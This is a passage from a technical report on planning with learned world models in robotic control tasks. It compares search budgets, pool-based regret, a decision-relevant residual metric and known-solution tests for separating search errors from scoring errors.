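Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. It tests whether a plan's actions agree with the movement that the model predicts for them:

1. Train a small network on the recorded data to infer, from two consecutive latent states, the sum of the five commands between them.
2. For each candidate plan, apply this network to every pair of consecutive predicted states.
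3. Compare the inferred sums with the sums of the planned commands. The mean squared difference is the residual r(a).
4. Rank the candidates by C(a) + β · (σ_C/σ_r) · r(a) instead of C(a).

Here σ_C and σ_r are the standard deviations of predicted cost and residual across the round's candidates, and the weight β is between 0.25 and 2. The network infers sums of commands because many sequences of five commands lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom it explained 96% of the variance in these sums. A network that inferred the individual commands did no better than predicting their average.

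The results for CEM's final plan on Wall are:

| Method | Success | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39% | 52% |
| Actions limited to the training range | 52% | 37% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Labels corrected with the simulator | 82% | 5% |
| Labels corrected from the images | 85% | 3% |

Stopping CEM at its best round gives 56%, and penalizing plans on which five versions of the model disagree gives 61%. The round-trip check comes close to the corrected models without using any information about the label error, and it adds at most 3.1% to planning time. It also raises success from 64% to 79% for CEM on Cube, and from 56% to 94% for MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM.

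The check can lower success where the planner already works. Success fell from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM, and from 100% to 92% on PointMaze with DINO-WM. The check penalizes any plan whose actions the small network can't recover, including good plans, so it makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before using it.

Replanning can hide the problem entirely. The released Wall protocol stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again. After its second plan, CEM had solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

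### The Wall curve in bits, regret and share

Bits measured on predicted cost rise throughout the search, because fewer and fewer random plans have a predicted cost as low. Suppose predicted cost is proportional to the squared distance from a target on a flat floor, and random plans end at points spread evenly around it. The fraction of random plans below a given cost is then proportional to that cost, so reducing the cost by a factor of 30 to 200 adds 5 to 8 bits.

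Bits measured on real cost fall after round 11, at least for the median plan. Measuring bits by success or failure gives a rough estimate of the drop. Suppose one random plan in 1,000 solves a Wall problem (an invented figure). A successful plan then has about 10 bits and a failed one has none, so the average is about 10 times the success rate.

For regret, let the oracle know in hindsight which of CEM's first 30 plans, if any, solves each problem. It then solves 122 of the 148 problems, or 82%. The share is the planner's success rate divided by the oracle's, with failure on every problem as the baseline. The figures below are the author's arithmetic from the published success rates:

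| Rounds | Success | Bits on the success test | Regret in success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 56% | 5.6 | 26 points | 68% |
| 30 | 39% | 3.9 | 43 points | 48% |
| 60 | 28% | 2.8 | 54 points | 34% |

Regret is lowest and the share is highest at round 11. Average bits halve between rounds 11 and 60, regardless of the success rate of random plans. A statement such as "this planner gets 48% of the attainable value" is therefore incomplete without the number of rounds.

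The share after 30 rounds is 1 minus the adversarial rate. The adversarial rate is a kind of normalised regret, where the pool contains one plan from each round and the baseline is total failure instead of a random pick. A longer search has more chances to solve a problem at least once, so adversarial rates from searches of different lengths are hard to compare.

The round-trip check has a share of about 92%, measured against the same 122 problems. A planner with the check no longer minimizes predicted cost alone, so it will usually have fewer bits on that cost than plain CEM. The check nearly doubles the number of goals the agent reaches, but anyone who measured optimization only inside the model would conclude that it weakens the planner.

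### Why the search budget is a poor substitute

The number of plans scored is easy to count, which makes it tempting as a measure of optimization. But the same number can be far too small for one task and wasteful for another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, present a method called SufficientPlan that looks for a smaller budget with nearly the same success as the full 9,000 plans. For CEM it works as follows:

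1. Start with 300 plans, which is one round.
2. Run the small search and the full search on the same episodes. Count the episodes that only the small search solves and those that only the full search solves.
3. From these counts, calculate the probability that the small search loses no more than two percentage points of success.
4. Accept the budget if this probability is at least 95%, and reject it if the probability of a larger loss is at least 95%. Otherwise add more episodes, up to 100.
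5. If the budget is rejected or still undecided, add another 300 plans and repeat.

Li and colleagues applied this to 16 combinations of model and task. The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search and averaged 30%. On 100 new episodes per combination, success was equal or better in 12 cases and at most two points lower in another two. The largest losses were six and three points, both on PushT. The results for LeWM show how much the budget varies even with one type of model and one planner:

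| Task | Accepted budget | Success with the full search | Success with the accepted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
| TwoRoom | 30% | 91% | 91% |
| PushT | 50% | 85% | 88% |
| Reacher | 80% | 82% | 82% |

These budgets may be larger than necessary, because a smaller one could have worked without producing enough evidence for the method to accept it. Others may be too small. In two PushT trials with another model, the method accepted a budget after 20 episodes at a probability of 95.6%. When Li and colleagues added the remaining 80 episodes, the probability fell to 51% in one trial and 80% in the other. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result makes such errors more likely.

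Two searches can also succeed equally often with different plans. With INTACT, a model that starts the search from a learned policy's proposal, searches of 8 and 30 rounds each solved 96 of 100 PushT episodes, but their first block of actions differed in all 100, and each solved two episodes that the other did not. On Reacher, a single round with INTACT succeeded in 100% of episodes and the full search in 85%.

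Smaller experiments show the same dependence on the task. In *When to Refine*, Huang (2026) ran LeWM with CEM on 32 trials per task. On PushT, the planner solved 15 trials with 5 rounds, 30 with 15 rounds and 29 with 30 rounds. On Cube, it solved 25 trials with either 5 or 30 rounds, though planning took more than three times as long with 30. Each Cube setting solved three trials that the other failed.

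The budget is even less informative when planners generate their candidates differently. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded behaviour to propose plans for AntMaze, and used the world model only to choose among them. With a small pool of proposals, this planner succeeded in 68.7% of episodes and used about 360 times less computation than the gradient planner, which succeeded in 67.6%. In a separate test, giving the gradient planner five times as many starting plans at the lowest level did not improve its success rate, which was 70%, compared with 72% without the extra plans.

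*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) replaces search with a small network trained to choose the next action from LeWM's current state, the goal state and the time left. The network succeeded in about 99% of Cube episodes without scoring any plans, compared with 67% for CEM with 9,000 plans per search. Part of this advantage may come from feedback, because the network sees a new image after every command, while CEM commits to 25 commands at a time.

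*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) compares four controllers on 16 PushT scenes, all with the same LeWM predictor. The first is a variant of CEM, and the second uses gradient descent with Adam. The third is Chen's own small network, which adjusts a plan using the gradient of its cost. The fourth is LePlanner, a larger network that its developers trained to refine plans in three steps.

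| Controller | Plans scored | Planning and encoding time | Scenes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM variant | 73,177 | 49 s | 2 |
| Adam | 4,318 | 218 s | 7 |
| Chen's network | 1,230 | 59 s | 8 |
| LePlanner | 216 | 6 s | 16 |

Here, the more plans a controller scored, the fewer scenes it solved, so the number of plans scored is a poor guide to performance. Time is little better, since the slowest controller solved seven scenes and the fastest solved all of them. Chen cautions that the controllers also differ in size, training and starting plans, and that LeWM or LePlanner may have seen some of the scenes in training. The table therefore doesn't show that scoring fewer plans caused the better results.

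A second experiment by Chen better isolates the effect of extra search. It tests two related predictors on eight scenes, for 16 cases. In each case the agent executed the same first ten commands, and Chen's network then made 4, 8 or 12 updates to the next plan. Every later plan got eight updates. The agent succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12 updates, and the extra updates never turned a failure into a success.

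Both losses occurred in a single scene. With one predictor, going from 4 to 8 updates lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 and turned success into failure. With the other, the failure came at 12 updates, when the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5. Chen lists several possible causes, including prediction errors, a misleading latent distance and the decisions that followed. One scene isn't enough to identify the cause or to estimate how often extra search does harm. It does show that a lower predicted cost can precede a worse outcome when everything before the decision is identical.

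More search helps when the planner is still missing good plans. Zhang and Li found that planning once per PushT episode with a small search succeeded in 12.5% of episodes. When they gave that single plan as much search as a replanning agent would use over the whole episode, it succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes (49%), compared with 52 for replanning with the same total search. Jia and colleagues found that a search four times as large lowered real cost on PushT, most clearly with DINO-WM, but not on Metaworld.

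## Executing the planner's candidates: regret within a pool

When a plan fails, either the search never found a plan that works, or it found one and the planner chose another. Zhang and Li told these cases apart by executing the planner's candidates as well as its final plan. They used the released JEPA-WM and DINO-WM checkpoints on PointMaze, PushT and Wall, and JEPA-WM alone on Metaworld, with 144 episodes per task. At the start of each episode they ran a small CEM search (five rounds of 64 plans) and put together four pools of 64 plans:

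- the first round of the search, which CEM draws before any selection
- the last round of the search
- recorded action sequences from similar starting states
- scripted sequences, such as holding one command or oscillating

They executed every plan for 30 commands from the same starting state and measured its task error. Normalised regret, defined earlier, is 0 if the plan with the lowest predicted cost is the best in its pool, 1 if it is only as good as a random pick, and above 1 if it is worse.

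| Task | Model | First round | Last round | Recorded | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

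On PointMaze, PushT and Wall, predicted cost picks better plans than chance from every pool, but it does worst on the plans CEM ends up with. Zhang and Li suggest this is because the same predicted cost has already filtered these plans for several rounds, so they differ mainly in ways the model can't resolve. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, 1 minus normalised regret equals the correlation ρ. A rise in normalised regret from 0.31 to 0.58, as on PushT, would then mean that the errors went from about as large as the real differences between plans to about twice as large. As with the late Wall plans in the previous section, this could happen without the errors growing, if the real differences shrank.

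Normalised regret can also rise while the chosen plan improves, because it compares a plan only with its own pool. On PushT with JEPA-WM, the plan with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 2.8% of episodes in the first round and 18.1% in the last, but the pool had improved too.

### Scoring the real outcomes

To find out how much of the regret comes from the predictor, Zhang and Li ranked the same plans by real cost. They also ranked them by real cost computed with the goal of a different episode. If the ranking really depends on the goal, this second control should do no better than chance. The figures are for JEPA-WM and the last round:

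| Task | Predicted cost | Real cost | Real cost, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Metaworld | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On PointMaze, nearly all of the regret comes from prediction errors. On PushT, a perfect predictor would barely reduce it, because the latent distance itself ranks these plans badly.

Using the wrong goal gives chance results or worse on the first three tasks, as it should. For PushT's scripted sequences, however, real cost gives a regret of 0.36 with the right goal and 0.38 with the wrong one. Some of those sequences are presumably bad for almost any goal, so a low regret there is little evidence that the distance tracks the goal.

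Predicted cost is an unreliable score on Metaworld. Its regret looks normal in the first round, at 0.34, but by the last round predicted cost is hardly distinguishable from a random pick. On recorded sequences, it does far worse than a random pick. At least one recorded sequence succeeded in 38 of the 144 episodes, but the model never ranked a successful one first. A random pick from those 38 pools would have succeeded 7.6% of the time. Real cost does almost as badly, with a regret of 1.75.

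A separate test on Metaworld points to the predictor instead. It used 32 scripted plans from each of 750 starting states, and the model never ranked the best plan first. Its top choice held the gripper still in 491 cases and moved it at random in 254. On the 100 starting states where Zhang and Li also computed real cost, the model ranked the best plan first 55% of the time. But it did so 58% of the time when given the wrong goal, probably because the best plan in most cases was the same movement, as far as possible in one fixed direction. All of these results come from one checkpoint.

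### Three metrics for one choice

Success rates allow all three kinds of measurement on one pool. The baseline is a random plan from the pool, the planner's choice is the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and the oracle succeeds whenever any plan in the pool does. The planner's result can then be expressed as the number of doublings of the baseline success rate, the share of the attainable improvement (the pool share from earlier), or the shortfall from the oracle. The table below gives Zhang and Li's success rates for the last round with JEPA-WM, and the final three columns are this report's calculations. The full search has 30 rounds of 300 plans.

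| Task | Search | Random | Chosen | Any | Doublings | Share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 34.0% | 56.2% | 90.3% | 0.7 | 39% | 34 points |
| PushT | Small | 1.8% | 18.1% | 26.4% | 3.3 | 66% | 8 points |
| Wall | Small | 3.9% | 29.9% | 36.1% | 2.9 | 81% | 6 points |
| PointMaze | Full | 76.9% | 75.7% | 91.7% | 0.0 | −8% | 16 points |
| PushT | Full | 66.7% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 0 | 0% | 2 points |
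| Wall | Full | 71.7% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 0.05 | 21% | 10 points |

With the small search, the model selects better on PushT than on PointMaze by all three metrics, even though the chosen plan succeeds three times as often on PointMaze. A random PointMaze plan already succeeds a third of the time, so even the oracle gains only 1.4 doublings. The ranking of PushT and Wall depends on the metric, since PushT has more doublings but Wall has the higher share and the smaller shortfall.

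The share also depends on whether we measure success or task error. On PushT, a normalised regret of 0.58 means a share of 42% in task error, but the same choices obtain 66% of the attainable successes. On PointMaze, both shares happen to be 39%.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed percentile bits, which depend on how few plans do at least as well as the chosen one. Doublings of a success rate are a different measure. If the pool of 64 plans is the base distribution, no choice from it can score more than 6 percentile bits.

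The two quantities can differ widely. In PushT pools that contain at least one successful plan, 6.8% of plans succeed on average. If every such pool had this success rate, a successful choice would score 3.9 bits on the success test. A failed choice scores zero, so the average over all episodes would be 0.7 bits, compared with 3.3 doublings.

### Strong selection that has already happened

After the full search on PushT, the chosen plan and a random member of the last round both succeed 66.7% of the time. Measured on that pool alone, the planner appears to do no optimizing, because CEM has narrowed its distribution so far that the 300 plans nearly always all succeed or all fail. By the author's count from the published rates, all of them succeed in 85 episodes and all of them fail in 45. The choice of plan can affect success only in the other 14, where the pool is mixed.

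The earlier rounds did the work. Only ten of the 9,216 first-round PushT plans that Zhang and Li executed succeeded, or about 0.11%. Going from there to 66.7% takes 9.3 doublings. The next table splits the doublings for JEPA-WM into those between a random first-round plan and a random last-round plan, and those from the final choice (again the author's arithmetic):

| Task | Small search: rounds | Small search: final choice | Full search: rounds | Full search: final choice |
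|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| PushT | 4.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Wall | 7.5 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 0.05 |

The Wall figures are rough, because only two first-round plans succeeded there.

The final choice can also add nothing because the model fails to pick out the successful plans in a mixed pool. On PointMaze, 82 of the 144 pools still contain both successful and failing plans after the full search. In those pools, the chosen plan succeeds 72% of the time and a random one 74%. The share of the possible gain that the model's choice captures is close to zero on both PointMaze and PushT, but better selection could add 15 points of success on PointMaze and only two on PushT.

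The agent executes the mean of the elites rather than the chosen plan. With the small search, the mean did better than the chosen plan on PointMaze (61.8% against 56.2%) and worse on PushT (12.5% against 18.1%).

The candidates in a pool often all succeed or all fail outside CEM too. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which generate an action sequence together with a picture of its result. They drew 16 candidates in each of 48 simulated kitchen situations, executed all of them and let the same policy finish each episode. A random candidate led to success 68.9% of the time, and the best available one 79.2%. Only six of the 48 pools contained both successes and failures, so perfect selection would raise the success rate by just 0.2 doublings. In full episodes with four candidates per decision, selecting with the best of 17 scoring rules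 led to success 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% without selection, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### How replanning raises success without better selection

Zhang and Li also let the agent replan after every five commands instead of executing all 30. The model, the predicted cost and the settings of each search stayed the same. These are the success rates with JEPA-WM:

| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Full search, one plan | Full search, replanning |
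|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| PushT | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

With the small search on PointMaze, replanning raises the success rate almost to the 90.3% that an oracle would get from the first pool. However, selecting with the model still misses more than a third of the successes available in that pool. Replanning limits the harm from a bad choice because the agent follows it for only five commands before searching again from the ball's actual position.

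Part of the gain could come from the extra search, because an agent that replans runs six searches per episode. Extra search doesn't explain the gain on PointMaze, where replanning with at most 1,920 scored plans beat a single plan chosen after scoring 9,000. It may well explain the gain on PushT, where a single search of equal total size did better than replanning, as the previous section described.

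Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, work out what a stale plan costs. Their regret covers a whole episode and compares the planner with an optimum that knows the true dynamics. If the agent executes m steps before it replans, the bound on regret contains the term

m · Lₘ² · E

E is the prediction error that accumulates between replans, summed over the episode. Lₘ is the largest factor by which the real dynamics can amplify a small deviation over m steps, and it can grow exponentially with m. For example, when an agent opens a door by pushing close to the hinge, a small hand movement turns the door a long way, so an old plan quickly goes wrong. The bound assumes that the errors are small enough to keep the agent near the optimal path.

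Cheng and colleagues therefore replan only when the agent has drifted too far from the prediction, and they tolerate less drift where the dynamics are sensitive. On a physical Franka arm, this succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with over 80% fewer calls to the model than replanning at every step, which succeeded in 34.

Replanning can raise success without better selection, and success can also fall when selection improves. Zhang and Li trained a network on PointMaze to estimate how many time steps separate two states, and used it to rank plans. On fixed pools, this cut the mean regret of the top choice from 2.64 to 1.33. But success fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 28 when the network reranked the planner's own candidates, and to 21 when it guided the whole search. Regret was measured on the ball's velocity as well as its position, while success depended only on position. In most of the episodes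 that the network lost, its plan ended closer to the goal when velocity was included in the distance.

*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (Zhu, Li and Zhu, 2026) found a similar mismatch on Reacher, where halving part of a model's response to actions raised both its regret on first-round plans and its success rate. The paper's regret measure compares the model's 30 elites with the 30 best of 300 plans and divides the difference by the range of distances in the pool, so a random pick does not score 1 and the numbers can't be compared with Zhang and Li's.

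### Selection regret and objective regret

Lu and colleagues compared models on a fixed pool of 128 plans taken from the end of a full CEM search. They executed each plan and had every model score it. Fixing the pool removes a common confound, because changing the model in a running planner also changes which plans it searches and which states it reaches.

Let q be task error. Let j be the plan with the lowest predicted cost, k the plan with the lowest real cost and m the plan with the lowest task error. Then

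q_j − q_m = (q_j − q_k) + (q_k − q_m)

The first bracket is the selection part of the regret, which comes from prediction errors. The second is the objective part, which would remain if the model predicted every outcome perfectly. If the three plans leave a cube 6 cm, 3 cm and 2 cm from its target, the regret is 4 cm, of which 3 cm is selection and 1 cm is objective. The selection part can be negative, because a prediction error sometimes leads the planner to choose a better plan than the one with the lowest real cost.

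Lu and colleagues call a choice near-optimal if its task error exceeds the lowest in the pool by no more than a quarter of the success threshold. In 28% to 94% of all states, depending on the model and task, the planner's choice was not near-optimal but the candidate with the lowest real cost was. In at most 20% of states, neither was near-optimal.

In Lu and colleagues' test, 49% of DINO-WM's choices on PushT were wrong in a way that perfect prediction would have avoided, which seems to contradict Zhang and Li's finding that real cost hardly helps on that task. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, also found that prediction matters on PushT. With LeWM, scoring real outcomes instead of predicted ones raised the rank correlation with task error from 0.19 to 0.63. The candidate pools may explain the difference, since Zhang and Li took theirs from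 the end of a much smaller search. If so, whether the predictor or the latent distance is the bottleneck depends on how far the search has gone.

### The decision-relevant residual

An error that raises every predicted cost by the same amount is harmless, as noted earlier, and so is one that doubles every predicted cost. Lu and colleagues remove both kinds of error and call what is left the decision-relevant residual, or DRR. If ĉ is a plan's predicted cost and c its real cost, then

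DRR = the smallest possible value of max |αĉ + β − c|

where the maximum is over the plans in the pool, and α > 0 and β may be chosen freely. An invented pool of three plans shows why this differs from ordinary accuracy:

| Plan | Real cost | Predicted by model 1 | Predicted by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 22 | 22 |

The two models are about equally inaccurate, with summed squared errors of 521 and 525. Model 1's predictions are exactly twice the real cost plus 10, so its DRR is zero and the planner picks plan A. For model 2, the best fit has α = 0.4 and still leaves an error of 0.9, and the planner picks plan B.

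Lu and colleagues prove that the chosen plan's regret in real cost is at most twice the DRR. This holds because, after the best rescaling, the chosen plan still has the lowest predicted cost and every plan's predicted cost is within one DRR of its real cost. In the example, the regret is 1 and the bound is 1.8. The bound does not cover task error, which depends on how well the latent distance matches the task.

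The experiments use an average version of the DRR, √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real cost within one pool. If ρ is negative, the value is 1.

An error in the predicted latent state is more complicated than an error in cost. If the model shifts all predicted end states by the same vector, this has the same effect as moving the goal the opposite way, which can reorder the plans if the shift is large compared with their distance from the goal. Min and colleagues measured the effect of these shared errors in four models on four tasks. The shared part made up most of the squared prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those, correcting only the remaining part improved the ranking and the elites more than correcting only the shared part, although it left more squared error. A shared error is therefore often harmless, but not always, since correcting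 the shared part helped more on PushT and Reacher when they executed the plans that LeWM chose after each correction.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, use a similar name, decision-relevant prediction error, for the error on only those parts of the state that affect the decision, such as the position of a key the agent needs. In a small grid world, two models with almost the same total error succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes, because the more successful model's errors were on irrelevant details. This measure requires knowing which parts of the state matter, which is easy in a grid world but hard with a latent vector. The DRR doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require executing the candidates in the pool.

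### Equal gains in accuracy, unequal gains in choice

Lu and colleagues trained six released model-and-task pairs further, with three training recipes each. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases. For DINO-WM on PushT and LeWM on Cube it fell by the same 23% on the pools they used for development. They then measured how much of the starting model's selection regret disappeared on new pools:

| | Fall in squared error | Fall in DRR | Selection regret removed |
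|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 23% | 19% | 57% |
| Cube, LeWM | 23% | 3% | 8% |

On Cube, training mostly removed errors common to all plans. It changed which plan the model picked in 80% of the development pools, but only 13% of the picks improved, while 16% got worse and the rest tied. The 8% in the table is too small to distinguish from no change.

Across all 18 cases, the improvement in choice had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the fall in DRR and 0.61 with the fall in squared error. The cases are not independent, since they come from only six pairs, and the three recipes for DINO-WM on PushT all gave large improvements. It is plausible that the correlation is stronger for DRR, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

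Cube may have a second problem. Min and colleagues found that even real cost had almost no rank correlation with the cube's distance from its target, for all five model families they tested. A lower DRR would then do little to bring the cube closer to its target. Lu and colleagues, however, found that choosing by real cost was usually near-optimal. Both findings can hold if many plans leave the cube in almost the same place, because tiny differences in distance affect a rank correlation but not a test with a tolerance.

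Lu and colleagues also reduced the residual without further training, by averaging the standardized predicted costs of three checkpoints and penalizing plans on which the checkpoints disagree. On PushT with LeWM and replanning, success rose from 89.6% with one checkpoint to 92.0%. A single checkpoint that scored three times as many plans, using the same amount of compute, reached 89.3%. The advantage is barely larger than chance would explain, but it suggests that a planner at this stage gains more from better scoring than from a larger search. Averaging helps only with errors the checkpoints don't share, and checkpoints from the same recipe shared at least 72% of theirs.

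### What a pool leaves out

Pool regret compares the chosen plan only with the other plans that the search sampled, so a planner that picks the best of 64 useless plans has zero regret. In the first round on Metaworld, Zhang and Li measured a fairly low regret of 0.34, although none of the sampled plans succeeded in any episode.

The result depends as much on the pool and the cost function as on the model. In a separate test with scripted plans, Zhang and Li judged PushT by how much of the target the block covered. The top choice had a mean regret of 0.222, compared with 0.207 for a random pick, which gives a normalised regret of 1.07. The same checkpoint scores about 0.3 on three of the four pools in the main test.

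Low regret also does not show that planning is worthwhile. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) added simulated variations of the demonstrations to a small model's training data for PushT. The model's regret when choosing from a shared pool of 256 plans fell from 7.6 to 2.8, and the block's coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4%. But a policy that imitated the demonstrations without planning achieved 78.3% coverage.

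The greatest practical obstacle is still the need for a simulator that can restore a saved state. Zhang and Li executed about 37,000 plans per task for their four pools. *MA-WAM* (2026), which applies the same normalised regret to teams of agents, also restores the simulator before each candidate. For SMAC, a benchmark based on the game StarCraft, it instead uses a different check suited to that simulator's interface. JEPA-WM's release includes recordings from a real robot, but Zhang and Li had to leave them out because a recording shows the outcome of only one of the 64 candidate action sequences.

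## Known solutions as a test of search and scoring

Executing a pool of candidates shows whether the planner passed over a good plan in it, but not whether the model would have recognized a better plan outside it. Jia and colleagues test this with a plan that they already know to succeed. After a failed search, they compute the known solution's predicted cost in the same way as the planner scores its own candidates, and compare the two:

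- If the known solution is cheaper than every candidate, the failure is a search error. The model would have ranked the known solution first, but the planner never tried it.
- If any candidate is at least as cheap, the failure is a scoring error.

In one PushT task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091 and the best recorded candidate had 0.33, so the failure was a search error. In a Metaworld task where a robot arm must open a door, CEM's lowest-cost plan had a predicted cost of 0.79 and the known solution had 1.00, so this was a scoring error. When executed, CEM's plan left the door half open, at a real cost of 1.67.

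The known solutions mostly come from demonstrations. Jia and colleagues execute 30 consecutive recorded commands in the simulator and use the final camera image as the goal, so the known solution has a real cost of zero. A scoring error then requires prediction errors that together are at least as large as the real gap between the two plans. In the door task, the model overestimated the cost of the known solution by 1.00 and underestimated the cost of CEM's plan by 0.88. These errors total 1.88, which is more than the real gap of 1.67.

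The test is older than world models. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls it the Optimization Verification test and applies it to speech recognition, translation and helicopter control. He notes that the reference only has to be better than what the system produced, even if it isn't optimal, so a human pilot's landing can serve as the reference.

Machine translation also shows that removing all of a system's search errors can make it worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched a translation model exhaustively and found that the usual approximate search misses the top-scored translation for most sentences. But for more than half of the sentences, the top-scored translation is empty.

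### Diagnoses in four environments

The Metaworld tasks cover seven kinds of manipulation, and success requires both the object and the hand to end within 5 cm of their goals. RoboCasa is a photorealistic kitchen simulator in which an arm reaches for a bottle and picks it up. Both models tested in RoboCasa learned from recordings of real robots. In every environment, the agent executes a single plan without replanning.

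| Environment | Model | Tasks | Failures | Known solution cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Most failures on PushT and Wall are search errors, while all failures on Metaworld and RoboCasa are scoring errors. The RoboCasa result provides little evidence about handling objects, because an arm that stands still solves 69 of the 90 tasks.

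Jia and colleagues checked the labels on 64 other PushT tasks by executing 900 of the 9,000 candidates from each search. A perfect choice among these 900 would have fixed only 3 of the 20 failures. In the other 17, the known solution scored better than all 900 candidates.

On the 96 PushT tasks, they also added 100 recorded action sequences from other demonstrations to CEM's final candidates. They chose sequences in which the pusher started and ended in roughly the right places. This raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM, for about 1% more computation. All 30 repaired failures were search errors. On Metaworld, the planner picked a recorded sequence in only one of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM, because CEM had nearly always found a sequence with a lower predicted cost.

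Zhang and Li reached a similar conclusion about PushT and Wall, where most of their small-search pools contained no successful plan, which they call a failure of coverage. A known solution is still needed to show whether the model would have ranked a successful plan first, because missing coverage alone doesn't show this.

The Wall result and Tian and colleagues' finding that DINO-WM's longer searches there replace working plans with failing ones can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because one failure can involve both a scoring error and a search error. The final plan may have a lower predicted cost than an earlier plan that worked, but a higher predicted cost than a route through the door that CEM never tried. Preferring the final plan to the earlier one is then a scoring error, and missing the route through the door is a search error. The two studies also used different problems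 and CEM settings.

On Metaworld, the scoring errors don't come from searching too much. When Jia and colleagues cut the search to a tenth of its size on 28 development tasks, the number solved with DINO-WM fell from 13 to 9, and none of the failures was a search error. Scoring 450 plans was enough to find one that the model rated above the known solution.

### Real and predicted outcomes compared with AUROC

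We can't tell from a scoring error alone whether the latent distance could distinguish success from failure if the predictions were right. To test this, Jia and colleagues computed the cost of executed Metaworld plans on both the predicted and the real outcomes, and measured how well each cost separates successes from failures.

Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. For example, if two successes cost 1 and 3 and two failures cost 2 and 4, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 1 if every success has a lower cost than every failure, and averages 0.5 if cost is unrelated to success.

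With DINO-WM, real cost had an AUROC of 0.94 and predicted cost 0.54, which is close to chance. These figures mix plans from different tasks. Among 450 pairs of a success and a failure from the same task, real cost ordered 98% correctly and predicted cost only 25%.

Predicted cost does worse than chance here because the comparison includes plans that CEM selected for their low predicted cost, and most of those plans failed. The 25% therefore doesn't measure how well the model ranks ordinary plans. On RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues compared recorded sequences that no search had selected, and DINO-WM still had an AUROC of only 0.55 on predicted outcomes, compared with 0.89 on real ones.

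The known-solution test can't reveal a bad latent distance. The known solution ends exactly at the goal image, so no plan can have a lower real cost. With a perfect predictor, every failure would count as a search error (barring ties), even if the distance gave the search no guidance on the way to the goal. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) reports that LeWM on TwoRoom reaches 94% of goals that are 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, and attributes the drop to the objective rather than the predictions. A search error can therefore be a reason to improve the distance instead of searching longer.

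### The same regret from opposite causes

The test measures regret in predicted cost, treating the known solution as the oracle's plan and the candidate with the lowest predicted cost as the planner's. Positive regret means a search error, and regret of zero or less means a scoring error. Regret is 0.24 in the PushT example and −0.21 in the door task. CEM's door plan also has at least as many bits of selection on predicted cost as the known solution. By either measure, CEM's plan does at least as well on predicted cost as a plan that works, so optimizing predicted cost further is unlikely to open the door.

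Regret measured in success rate does not show this difference. Jia and colleagues ran a harder version of PushT, with goals 60 commands away instead of 30. CEM with JEPA-WM failed 19 of 32 tasks there. On Metaworld, CEM with DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 tasks. The known solution always succeeds, so the regret is 59 percentage points in the first case and 60 in the second. With total failure as the baseline, the planner achieves about 40% of the attainable value in both cases.

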